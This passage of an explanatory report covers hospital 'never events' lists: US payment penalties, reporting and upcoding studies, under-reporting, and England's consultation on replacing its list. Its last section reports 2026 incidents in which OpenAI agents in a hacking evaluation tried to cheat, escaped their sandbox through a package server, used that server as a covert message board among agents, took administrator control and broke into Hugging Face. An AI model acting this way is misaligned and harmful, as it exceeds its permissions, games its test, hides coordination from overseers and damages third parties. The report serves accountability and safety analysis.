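| Bloodstream infections from catheters | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
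| Urinary infections from catheters | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Falls causing injury | 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Pressure ulcers acquired in hospital | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.01 |

The trends for the two infections improved by about a tenth, while falls and pressure ulcers showed no significant change. Waters and colleagues suggested that financial pressure works where hospitals have good evidence about what to do. Hospitals had well-tested steps for preventing catheter infections but were much less certain how to prevent falls.

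The two studies therefore contradict each other on infections. Both used records kept for infection control or nursing quality, which are less vulnerable than billing data to hospitals changing how they code a complication when payment depends on it. But hospitals took part in the two databases for different reasons, whether by choice or requirement, and may have been at different stages of reducing infections when the rule began. Lee and colleagues also had a comparison infection, which helped them recognise improvement that would have happened without the rule. Such improvement is harder to separate from the rule's effect in a before-and-after comparison of listed conditions, and campaigns against bloodstream infections were spreading through American hospitals in the same years. This makes the null result somewhat more convincing as a test of the payment rule, though it does not explain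 the whole disagreement.

Those campaigns also complicate the English finding about weak controls. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units in Michigan that adopted a short set of hygiene steps. Staff used a checklist, colleagues could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. The study had no comparison group, but the fall was very large. A checklist is near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, yet it can apparently work when people enforce it and measure the results. The nerve-block campaign had no comparable enforcement or feedback.

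### The penalty programme

Medicare introduced a larger penalty in October 2014. Under the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, it scores hospitals on infections and other complications each year, and the worst-scoring quarter lose 1 per cent of their Medicare payments. Because the cut-off is relative, some hospitals lose money every year even if all of them improve.

Sankaran and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, studied about 15.5 million patient episodes at 3,238 hospitals, 708 of which were penalised in the first year. They compared hospitals just either side of the penalty cut-off, which are likely to be similar apart from the penalty. Penalised hospitals had 0.16 fewer listed conditions per 1,000 episodes afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence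 interval from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more). Deaths and readmissions did not change significantly either.

Penalised hospitals had averaged 2.72 listed conditions per 1,000 episodes, so the interval includes a possible reduction of almost a fifth. The estimate also covers only the effect of losing money. Every hospital faced the threat of a penalty, so comparing penalised and unpenalised hospitals would miss any improvement the threat caused.

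Sheetz and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing the threat by following complication rates in Michigan hospitals before and after the programme began. Complications were already becoming less common, and the programme was not associated with a faster decline.

### Separating the list from everything else

None of this research isolates the effect of listing an event as one that should never happen. The American studies estimate the effect of adding a payment rule when the Forum's list had already existed for at least six years. They also mostly concern harms that were not on the list. Waters and colleagues found improvement in two infections that were not on it, but none in falls and pressure ulcers, the two conditions that overlapped with it.

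Wrong-site surgery and similar events are too rare for these methods. According to Morrish Solicitors, 136 of the 229 NHS trusts in England reported at least one never event of any type in 2023/24, so 93 reported none. A hospital that goes from one event to zero may have become safer or been lucky.

England's figures have a different limitation, because the list applied to the whole country at once and there were no hospitals without it for comparison. The flat count for nerve blocks could mean that the list did nothing or that it prevented a rise. The first explanation is more plausible because the checks themselves changed so little, but the counts do not prove it.

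Researchers could test whether listing an event makes it rarer by checking whether wrong-tooth removals became more common after they were taken off the list, since dentists still report them as ordinary incidents. They could also compare American states, which began requiring reports of the Forum's events in different years. Both comparisons would have to allow for changes in reporting. Once a state requires reports, it will find events it used to miss, so its count can rise even while patients become safer.

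## How did the lists change reporting, record-keeping and accountability?

Hospitals and surgical centres in Minnesota reported 624 "adverse health events", the state's name for events on its list, in the year to October 2024. According to FOX 9's *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events*, the average before and during the pandemic was about 350 a year, yet the state's health department maintained that hospitals were becoming safer. This is possible because the number of reports depends on how hard staff look for events and how they classify them, as well as on how often patients come to harm.

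### Who reports, and to whom

Minnesota's law dates from 2003 and applies to all hospitals except federal ones, and to licensed outpatient surgical centres. Its list now has 29 events and largely follows the National Quality Forum's. Minnesota Statutes' *Facility Requirements to Report, Analyze, and Correct* requires a facility to report an event to the state's health commissioner within 15 working days of discovering it. The report names the facility but not the staff or the patient. The facility must then do a root cause analysis, which must consider staffing levels, and either act on the findings or explain why it will not. It must file the results within 60 days of the event. These files are confidential, but the state publishes a yearly report of the events at each institution.

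Minnesota Statutes' *Commissioner Duties and Responsibilities* forbids a system designed "to punish errors" by staff, but it lets the commissioner sanction a facility that reports late or skips the required analysis. The commissioner can also revoke the licence of a facility that neither corrects a problem nor explains why no correction is needed.

The law also gives some protection to facilities and clinicians who report promptly. Most listed events do not count as neglect or maltreatment under the state's other laws if the facility decides within 24 hours that the reporting law applies and then reports on time. State investigators do not have to open a separate case, and neither does the licensing board of a clinician who promptly told the hospital what happened. This protection does not cover potential crimes, such as sexual assault.

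The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) gives the latest figures. Over the usual 12 months, the number of events fell from 624 to 589. Pressure ulcers also declined but were still the most common event. Because the department switched to calendar years, this edition covers about 15 months, so comparing its full totals with the previous year's will show increases caused by the longer period. Its totals for 2025 include 26 deaths, 11 after falls and six after medication errors.

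NHS Improvement's 2018 policy told hospitals in England to report each never event to two national databases, which a newer service is now replacing. Staff must label an incident as a never event even if they are unsure. The hospital can remove the label later if the local body that pays for its services agrees, but it should record who approved the change and why. The hospital and the local body must each publish the number and type of events every year. The hospital's leaders are accountable for the event and the response to it, and deliberately failing to report one probably breaches the rules that the health regulator enforces.

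Under one English rule, if a surgeon finds a swab that another hospital left in a patient, the surgeon's hospital informs the other hospital but does not have to report the event as its own. The event then enters the national count only if the hospital that left the swab reports it.

### Looking harder

A count can depend heavily on how hard people search, as it does for blood clots after surgery. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so doctors find them only if they order a scan. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared hospitals' clot rates with how often they scanned patients. The study used Medicare claims covering 954,926 surgical discharges, according to the news service HealthDay. Hospitals that scanned least diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, and those that scanned most diagnosed 13.5, as the medical news site MDedge reported.

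Some hospitals may scan more because their patients have more clots. But hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often and still had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Bilimoria and colleagues concluded that the official measure was of limited use to patients looking for a good hospital.

The evidence on objects left inside patients is less direct. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory gives an early estimate of between 1 in 8,801 and 1 in 18,760 operations. A later analysis of administrative data and incident reports put the rate at 1 in 7,000, and a study of an institution that routinely X-rayed patients after surgery found 1 in 5,500. These figures suggest that searching finds more cases, but they come from different hospitals and years, so they don't measure how many more.

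The X-ray study, *Incidence and characteristics of potential and actual retained foreign object events* (Cima, Kollengode and Garnatz, 2008), helps to explain how events go unnoticed. It found that in most cases staff had recorded the count of swabs and instruments as correct, so a hospital that relied on the count alone would have had no reason to look further. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, a state that publishes each hospital's events, routinely takes X-rays after operations that open a body cavity, according to OR Manager's *A 4-year effort to prevent retained items*.

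Better searching may also raise a count before it helps lower it. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits recorded higher infection rates. It also describes two studies in which infections became less common the longer surveillance continued, most clearly after the fifth year. An AI developer that starts searching its old records, as Anthropic did in 2026, could see a similar early rise.

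### Deciding what counts

In Minnesota, the facility decides whether an event is reportable. The Minnesota Hospital Association's *Recommendations and Guidance for Application of the Adverse Health Event Definitions* (2026) is meant to make those decisions more consistent. Under this guidance, a hospital should report a patient's death after a fall unless an autopsy or the clinical team's review points to another cause.

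In two examples from the guidance, whether a death after a fall had to be reported depended on the judgement of the team that had treated the patient. One patient broke their nose in a fall and died a week later. There was no autopsy, but the team attributed the death to cancer, so the hospital did not have to report it. Another patient fell and hit their head in an emergency department, and died after a heart attack two days later. The team could not rule out the fall as a contributing cause, so the hospital had to report the death. Reporting also depends on the hospital's licence, so a serious fall in a clinic inside the hospital building does not count if the clinic is not on that licence.

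Hospitals have an incentive to decide that a borderline case does not count. They may act on it, but we cannot confirm this from the state's annual report, which does not show how many cases they considered and rejected.

Hospitals can also wrongly label incidents as never events. NHS England checked the incidents from April to June 2026 that hospitals in England had labelled as never events. In the older database, 2 of 66 did not appear to meet the definition, compared with 19 of 61, almost a third, in the newer one. Without that check, the change of database would have raised the national count. However, the check cannot find never events that hospitals filed as something else.

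Changes to the list have a larger and more predictable effect. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that Minnesota had 277 events in its established categories, up from 258 the year before. Four new categories brought the total to 308. Deaths in the established categories had fallen from 15 to 8, but the new categories raised the total to 13.

### Recording a condition as present on admission

Medicare's payment rule exempts complications that a patient already had on arrival, so a hospital gains if it records an infection that began on its wards as one the patient brought in. Economists call this error "upcoding", even when it is unintentional.

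In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati looked for upcoding of bloodstream and urinary infections from catheters. They used hospital stays from 2009 and 2010 for a random 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients. Claims data do not show where an infection really began, so they compared two groups of states. Eight states, including Minnesota, required hospitals to supply at least two of three details about an adverse event: the patient's record or billing number, a detailed description, and the cause. The other states had weaker rules or none.

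Hospitals in the eight strict states recorded fewer infections as present on admission and more as acquired in hospital than hospitals in other states did, even though they had lower death rates and did better on most measures of care. Better care should have produced the opposite pattern, with fewer infections acquired in hospital and more found by testing on arrival. Differences in how ill the patients were could not easily explain the pattern either, since sicker patients would raise both figures. The remaining explanation was that hospitals in the other states were mislabelling infections.

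Bastani and colleagues estimated that 10,817 (18.5 per cent) of the 58,520 infections that those hospitals recorded each year as present on admission had begun in hospital, at a cost to Medicare of about $200 million a year. The size of the estimate depends on the assumption that, after adjustment, patients in the two groups of states were equally prone to infection.

Direct checks of medical records have produced different results. Reviewers in a University of Michigan study judged that 18 of 80 urinary infections were wrongly coded as present on admission. Federal inspectors who reviewed a few hundred records from across the country found very little upcoding. Both samples were small. A wrong code also doesn't prove dishonesty, because the staff who prepare claims work from doctors' notes, which are often incomplete, and may not take a diagnosis from nurses' notes without asking a doctor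 to confirm it.

Having a state reporting system made no statistically significant difference by itself to how hospitals recorded infections. Recording did differ when states required details that officials could check, and it differed most when hospitals had to supply information about the patient, the event and the cause.

### Events that nobody reports

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has measured under-reporting by having clinicians read patients' medical records and then checking what the hospitals reported. Its 2012 report, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, used a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2008. The reviewers found 35 harmful events that state rules required hospitals to report, and the hospitals had reported three of them.

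Hospitals' own incident systems had no record of 31 of the other 32 events. Staff had often treated the bleeding or the infection without thinking of it as something to report. Most of the 35 events were not never events, since 22 came from Pennsylvania, which required reports of harm regardless of severity. But a related report by Levinson (2012) found that staff had not reported any of the never events in the sample either.

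HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined whether hospitals reported harmful events to outside bodies after recording them internally. Reviewers had identified 299 harmful events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, and hospitals confirmed they had recorded 94 of them. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94, but hospitals said they had reported only five. They had reported just one of the eight events that states required them to report. Two of the other seven had contributed to a patient's death.

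These numbers are too small for a reliable national rate, and the study counted "don't know" as "not reported". Still, the study shows that a hospital can know about an event and fail to report it. Confusion over the rules was one cause. Staff at one hospital thought an infection was present on admission, although it had developed more than three days after admission. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that narrow definitions of harm also kept many events out of hospitals' internal systems.

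Recording an event did not guarantee an investigation either. Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 recorded events with enough information to tell, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. A list with a fixed response is supposed to remove discretion over whether to investigate, but it can do this only for events that staff recognise as listed.

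### What an organisation faces afterwards

Public reports that name hospitals usually give a raw count of events. When Minnesota published its figures for 2023/24, the Mankato Free Press wrote that the local Mayo Clinic hospital had reported 15 events, including three care management events that caused serious injury. NHS England also publishes counts by hospital trust. Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals had the most from April to June 2026, with six. That could reflect the trust's size, its safety or its diligence in reporting, and the table doesn't include the number of operations, which would help readers judge.

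Withholding payment clearly gives hospitals a reason to record fewer events, although the American studies of infections found its effect on harm uncertain. Medicare's larger penalties depend partly on rates that hospitals report themselves, so honest reporting can cost a hospital money. The infection study argued that raising the penalties could make mislabelling worse. An article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) added that hospitals with higher reported rates may be the better ones. The researchers favoured detailed mandatory reports and targeted audits instead.

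England used to let the local bodies that pay for care impose financial sanctions after a never event. The Department of Health's *The list of “never events” 2011/12* quotes one respondent who was in "total agreement" with the idea. NHS Improvement removed the option in a policy published in January 2018, which took effect on 1 February. Its stated reason was that respondents to a consultation in late 2016 had said sanctions reinforced the perception of a "blame culture". The policy stressed that removing sanctions did not mean less effort to prevent never events, but it included no measurement of whether sanctions had reduced reporting.

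The Leapfrog Group, the American hospital-safety watchdog, concentrates on what a hospital owes the patient. The Leapfrog Group's *Responding to Never Events* lists nine actions that a hospital's policy must include:

- apologise to the patient and family;
- waive all costs directly related to the event;
- report it to an outside agency;
- carry out a root cause analysis;
- interview patients and relatives who are willing to contribute to that analysis;
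- tell them what the hospital will do to prevent a recurrence;
- support the staff involved;
- check every year that it followed the policy for each event;
- give patients a copy of the policy on request.

About a quarter of the more than 2,000 hospitals in Leapfrog's 2018 survey did not meet all nine of its standards for responding to never events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *25% of hospitals don’t respond properly to never events, Leapfrog says*. Leapfrog assesses whether a hospital has a policy that meets the standards, which is easier to verify than whether patients receive the apology the policy requires.

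The table sets out how each consequence probably affects disclosure, and how strong the evidence is.

| Consequence | Probable effect on disclosure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for failing to report (Minnesota) | Encourages | Reasoning from incentives |
| No separate neglect investigation after a prompt report (Minnesota) | Encourages | Reasoning from incentives |
| Detailed reports that officials can check | Encourages accuracy | Comparison of states by Bastani and colleagues |
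| Publishing raw counts by hospital | Discourages | Suspicion; the clot study shows only that comparisons can mislead |
| Withheld payment | Discourages | Indirect evidence of mislabelled infections; record reviews disagree |
| Financial sanctions (England, until 2018) | Discourages | Views in a consultation |
| Apology and waived costs (Leapfrog) | Unclear | The patient learns more, but the hospital pays for admitting the event |

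The evidence favours penalising hospitals for concealing events rather than for the events themselves, mainly because penalties for events fall only on hospitals that find and record them. It is less clear that penalties for concealment work without audits. The inspector general found widespread under-reporting in states where reporting was compulsory, and penalties for concealment do not cover events that neither the hospital nor the regulator has noticed.

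### Two hospitals: an invented example

Two imaginary hospitals, Ash and Birch, each perform 20,000 operations a year and have 20 events that belong on the list. Ash routinely X-rays patients after surgery and reviews a large sample of records every month, so it finds 16 of its events. Birch relies on staff to speak up and reviews a few records once a year, so it finds eight. Both report everything they find, and a regulator fines them £5,000 for each reported event.

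| First year | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| True number of events | 20 | 20 |
| Events found and reported | 16 | 8 |
| Reported events per 10,000 operations | 8 | 4 |
| Fine | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Events that nobody recognises | 4 | 12 |

Ash appears twice as dangerous as Birch and pays twice the fine, although the two hospitals are equally safe. Adjusting for the number of operations does not remove the difference, because both hospitals perform the same number.

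In the second year, Ash uses what it has learned to prevent five events. It has 15, finds 80 per cent of them as before, and reports 12. Birch prevents none of its 20 events and finds only four, because it has stopped reviewing records. The published figures fall by a quarter at Ash and by half at Birch. Ash is safer than it was the year before, but it looks three times as dangerous as Birch because it reports three times as many events.

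Suppose the regulator had sent independent reviewers to read the records at both hospitals, and they had found every event. If the regulator had then charged the £5,000 for each event a hospital did not report, instead of each one it did, the first-year fines would have been £20,000 for Ash and £60,000 for Birch.

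## Why is England replacing its list?

NHS England announced in September 2025 that it would look for a replacement for its never-events list. Never events are defined as wholly preventable, but two watchdogs had questioned whether the most common ones were. A 2024 consultation then found little support for leaving the system as it was. NHS England still wants some kind of list, but no longer wants to require that every event on it be wholly preventable.

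### What the watchdogs found

The health secretary asked the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, to find out why never events kept happening. Its inspectors visited 18 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, and the Commission reported in December 2018. In *Never Events Thematic Review*, a paper for a meeting that month, Edwards and Howes explain that the Commission hypothesised at the start that something was stopping hospitals from following the guidance correctly. Its interviews with 427 people supported this. National safety alerts did not explain how to carry out the required actions, managers delegated the work without coordinating it, and trusts felt overwhelmed by advice from many bodies.

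Edwards and Howes also faulted the definition of a never event for treating two kinds of event alike. A hospital can prevent some events with one or a few actions, such as removing a type of device, while preventing others depends on staff following a process correctly every time. A draft recommendation was for the framework to reflect this difference, but the published version was vaguer and called for a review "focusing on leadership and safety culture". According to APIL, an association of injury lawyers, the Commission's report found that a wholly technical approach could deal with only 4 per cent of never events.

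In January 2021 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated NHS accidents without assigning blame, reported the problem with the definition as its main finding. It compared ten of its own investigations, covering seven of the 15 types of event on the list. Those seven types accounted for more than 96 per cent of the never events recorded in 2018/19. The Branch found no strong systemic barrier in any of the ten cases.

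One case involved a man who needed two nerve blocks for ankle surgery. A trainee gave the first one correctly while the patient was awake and lying on his front. A consultant gave the second in the wrong leg while the patient was under general anaesthetic and lying on his back. The patient's oxygen level had fallen, and the trainee was busy repositioning his airway. The national safeguards against this error were a surgical checklist, written standards and the campaign reminding staff to stop and check.

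Equipment could fail too. The Branch gives the example of staff who find that an oral syringe won't connect to a line into a vein, so they transfer the medicine to a syringe that will.

The Branch studied only events that had happened, so it was bound to find barriers that had failed. It could not tell how often the same barriers had worked. Its argument about the type of barrier is stronger, because most of the barriers relied on somebody remembering to check.

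The Branch recommended that NHS England remove events that lacked strong barriers from the list and commission work to find better barriers. NHS England agreed that some barriers were weaker than it had thought, but replied that it had no work to commission because it was "not aware of significantly stronger barriers" that people thought possible. The Branch had suggested three: removing piped air from clinical areas, scanning implants before surgeons insert them, and tagging swabs.

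Later in 2021, hospitals received a national alert to discard nearly all their air flowmeters, and cases of patients receiving air instead of oxygen almost disappeared. If NHS England had immediately removed every event that the Branch had investigated, it would have removed this one just before hospitals gained a strong barrier against it. Existing barriers may be weak only because nobody has introduced a better one yet.

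### The consultation

NHS England ran a 12-week public consultation from February to May 2024. Its detailed findings give the votes for each of the four options.

| Option | What it would mean | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Keep the 2018 list and definition | 70 | 8% |
| Abolition | Have no list and rely on other reporting rules | 152 | 18% |
| A shorter list | Keep only events with strong systemic barriers | 224 | 26% |
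| A new system | Stop requiring every event to be wholly preventable | 418 | 48% |

The shorter list would have left out most of the never events that hospitals now report. NHS England's analysis found weak controls for events including wrong-site surgery, retained objects, wrong implants and misplaced feeding tubes, and these four types made up 353 of the 403 never events in 2025/26. Wrong-site surgery, which was Kizer's example of an event for which "never" really meant never, would have come off the list. Ten of the 109 people who commented in support of this option wanted events from their own specialty, such as surgery or blood transfusion, to stay. The consultation document made clear that those events would go, so some of these people may have chosen the wrong option.

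The new system was the most popular option and also the least defined. NHS England outlined two versions:

- A single list would cover serious, largely preventable events, as in the United States. NHS England would choose them according to national priorities, perhaps limit them to ten types, and review them every three years or so. It suggested the name "Priority Safety Events".
- A two-tier list would keep the term "never event" for the few events with strong barriers and add a second, limited group of largely preventable ones. APIL supported this version.

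NHS England said it would need to do more work before settling on either. People who voted for the new system were therefore rejecting the current definition more than choosing a particular design, and their comments were very similar to those from people who wanted abolition.

### Who answered

Individuals sent 744 of the 864 responses, and organisations sent the other 120. Only 52 of the individuals described themselves as members of the public or as patient safety partners, the patient and lay representatives who work with the NHS on safety. The others worked in health and social care. People and organisations in the acute sector, which mainly means hospitals, sent 62 per cent of all responses.

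The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the views of NHS staff or the public. Staff who had been through a never-event investigation may have been especially likely to respond. The survey also asked people to decide based on a document that set out the case for change. But staff protecting themselves does not fully explain the result, because the patients and members of the public who responded also preferred the new system, as did two patient organisations, the Patients Association and AvMA.

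In its summary of the results, NHS England gives the total as 854 responses, but its own figures for individuals and organisations add up to 864, as do the votes. Its claim that 66 per cent of respondents considered the framework unfit for purpose is also questionable. That figure is exactly the combined share who chose abolition or a new system. The survey asked about the framework's effectiveness and its future in a single question, so NHS England appears to have inferred respondents' views on effectiveness from their choices about the future. People who chose a shorter list also wanted change, but they may have thought that the framework worked well for events with strong barriers.

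### The case against the list

The official definition of a never event depends on the strength of the safeguards against it, but many people assume that never events are the worst things that can happen in a hospital. Aidan Fowler, NHS England's national director of patient safety, wrote in its *Evolving our approach to patient safety* that this misreading makes patients anxious and leads to disproportionate responses. The misreading has persisted since the consultation. *Medical errors* (Marshall, 2026), an article on a website for doctors, describes never events as preventable incidents "so serious they should never happen".

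The name can also lead people to blame staff. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch said that patients who hear that an event should never occur may conclude that somebody was negligent, that staff may blame themselves for an error the safeguards were unlikely to stop, and that some investigators may assume from the start that someone is at fault. Respondents to the consultation said that scrutiny from employers and regulators had harmed the wellbeing and careers of staff. This evidence is testimony, and we cannot tell from it whether staff fare worse after a never event than after any other serious incident. Financial sanctions cannot be the whole explanation, since England had dropped them six years earlier.

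The consultation document supports the objection with "normal accident theory", which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that in many risky systems, errors interact in ways that nobody expects and small ones quickly grow into large ones, so serious accidents will happen however hard people try to prevent them. If so, calling an accident a "never event" promises something that a hospital can't deliver. NHS England's *Never Event Framework consultation easy read summary* says a new list should have a different name because mistakes happen even when staff are doing their best.

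Another objection is that the list forces hospitals to do full investigations that may teach them little. The NHS's general policy, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, encourages hospitals to focus on the incidents with the most potential for improvement. But a hospital must fully investigate every never event, even if it already knows why the mistake keeps happening. Hospitals report about 400 never events a year, compared with around 2.4 million patient safety incidents of all kinds.

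Devlin (2021) made a related argument in *No more “never events”* on behalf of the MDU, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases. He called the concept "reductive" and thought that every incident deserved the same attention. But hospitals could not investigate 2.4 million incidents equally thoroughly, so somebody has to choose which ones get more attention. The disagreement is about whether a national list makes that choice better than individual hospitals would. The workload from compulsory investigations is probably not decisive, because the 370 never events in 2023/24 were spread across 136 trusts, an average of fewer than three each. The stronger objection is that another investigation of a wrong-site nerve block is unlikely to find anything new.

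Critics had raised some of these objections ten years before the consultation. *Developing a preliminary ‘never event’ list for general practice using consensus-building methods* (2014) warned that hospitals could not prevent every listed event and that expanding the list from eight types to 25 might dilute it. It also noted that the list was heavily weighted towards hospitals. Its own proposed list for family doctors included having no adrenaline at the surgery or on a home visit. The physician Carl Heneghan also argues that the national list is too narrow and misses most of the critical events that should never happen.

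### The case for keeping it

The few people who voted for no change were mainly concerned about public accountability. NHS England replies that other systems would still cover these incidents. Hospitals would have to record them in the national database, notify the regulator and, under a legal "duty of candour", tell patients what had happened. But telling a patient about a mistake does not tell the public how often it happens at that hospital. England could drop the name and still publish those counts, so the concern about accountability is a better argument for a public list than for the term "never event". Only three people defended the term itself, saying it was well understood.

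A more practical reason to keep a list is that it can help hospitals get money for equipment. A manager who argues that a purchase would prevent a never event may get it approved ahead of other requests. The evidence for this comes from comments in focus groups, with no figures for how much hospitals spent. The argument also applies only to events that equipment can prevent. It could help a hospital buy a device that stops doctors leaving guidewires in patients, but it would do little for nerve blocks while the only safeguard is a reminder.

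Tingle (2021), a lecturer in law, defended the full list in *What's in a Name?* against the Branch's recommendation to shorten it. Tingle argued that strong barriers do exist in some places, that the list deters poor practice and helps to educate staff, and that the definition's precise wording matters less than the idea behind it. The first point has some force, because a hospital may have no good excuse for lacking a reliable barrier that its neighbour has. But NHS England's focus groups looked for strong barriers against the surgical events and found none that would qualify. According to the appendix to NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation*, the revised national standards for surgery, published in 2023, still relied on people doing the right thing at the right time. The list can also do little to deter mistakes that careful people make while following the rules.

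Other researchers have focused on confusion about what the term means. Bowman, de Gorter and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying a list of healthcare “never events” to effect system change*, reviewed the lists in use and found that the differences between them made it harder for organisations to work together. Zaslow, Fortier and Garber (2024), in *The problem with ‘never events’* (*BMJ Quality & Safety*), called for a shared understanding of what a never event entails. England, for example, changed "largely preventable" to "wholly preventable" in its definition in 2015 but kept the events that failed the stricter test, while much of the public thought the term referred to severity.

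### Why both watchdogs changed their minds

The consultation document presented the shorter list as the option that met both watchdogs' recommendations, but by then neither of them preferred it.

The Branch's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), wanted to abolish the list. In *Retained swabs following invasive procedures*, it had recently asked NHS England to consider removing only that one kind of event. In its response to the consultation, HSSIB argued that even events with system-focused controls may not be wholly preventable. This follows from the Branch's earlier finding that staff could work around a specially designed syringe. If engineered barriers can fail, a shorter list would still include events that hospitals could not always prevent.

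HSSIB also said that labelling incidents as never events does not drive improvement, though in 2021 the Branch had said the framework supported some barriers and prevented some events. HSSIB is right that "wholly preventable" is too strong, but a barrier does not have to be perfect for its failure to be treated as exceptional. For example, one patient was still connected to air instead of oxygen in 2025/26, but such cases had become very rare.

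The Care Quality Commission chose the new system, provided it removed the negative associations the old name had for staff. It reasoned that strong barriers mean something different in healthcare because healthcare inherently depends on people, while other safety-critical industries can largely automate their barriers and keep people "as a last line of defence". In 2018 the Commission had put more emphasis on what the NHS could learn from those industries.

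Part of the difference comes from investment. Patient Safety Learning's *HSIB investigation wrong site surgery wrong tooth extraction* (2021) reports the Branch's finding that most safety-critical industries have spent heavily on identifying, analysing and checking their barriers, often because regulators required it. The NHS has not made the same investment. Some hospital barriers may therefore be weak because too little effort has gone into them, although it is hard to see how a hospital could automate a whole operation.

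Software can block an AI agent's connection to the internet, and an automated test can check the block before each run. For failures such as an agent reaching the internet, AI testing is closer to the industries the Commission had in mind than to surgery, so England's main reason for abandoning its definition may not apply.

### The replacement so far

NHS England chose the new system and began a "discovery phase" to develop and test alternatives. It wants the new framework to focus on learning instead of on "a definition based on strength of barriers", to support a just culture, and to cover more events in mental health and primary care. It also wants the list to reflect what matters to patients, which could conflict with the focus on learning because the events that most concern patients are not always the ones that offer the most to learn.

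Focus group participants agreed that the framework needed revising but disagreed about what should follow. Some thought the general incident policy might eventually make a separate list unnecessary. Others wanted a separate process based on the same principles. The general policy was still new when the groups met in 2023 and early 2024, so they had little experience of how well it worked by itself.

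NHS England aimed to finish the discovery phase within six months and then publish further plans. As of late 2026, it appears not to have announced a replacement. In figures drawn on 17 July 2026, NHS England (2026) still counted never events against the 2018 list and mentioned only the discovery phase. Hospitals must keep recording never events under the old definition until a new framework is ready.

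## What went wrong when AI agents left their boundaries in 2026?

Between January and September 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acted on real systems without authorisation. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to attack the company Hugging Face, and staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In several other incidents, the barrier was missing and nobody had checked for it.

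### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat and had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The usual filters against hacking were off for the test.

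The main barrier was a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server that could reach the internet. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in that server. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, argues that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed off. In the hierarchy of controls, OpenAI had an engineering barrier, while elimination would have meant having no server that linked the agents to the outside.

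| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other on the package server | No response until later in the month |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and probed the internal network | An alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
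| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the takeover, shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Restarted cyber evaluations with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert; staff began stopping the runs that day |
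| 20–21 July | | Made the link to Hugging Face, told the company, then told the public |

The incidents began with tasks that the agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents, but the sandbox blocked the links. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into a message board. ExploitGym may have included impossible tasks too. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

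The decision on 27 June is the hardest to understand. Responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, yet they let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the run would have given the company two weeks to find out what the agents were doing before any of them broke into Hugging Face.

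OpenAI had another chance on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the server. The responders rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws they knew about. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or understand what it meant. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC that night, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

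At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 parts of the live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's summary of its analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message channel between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

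Hugging Face detected the attack itself, contacted the police and the FBI, and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

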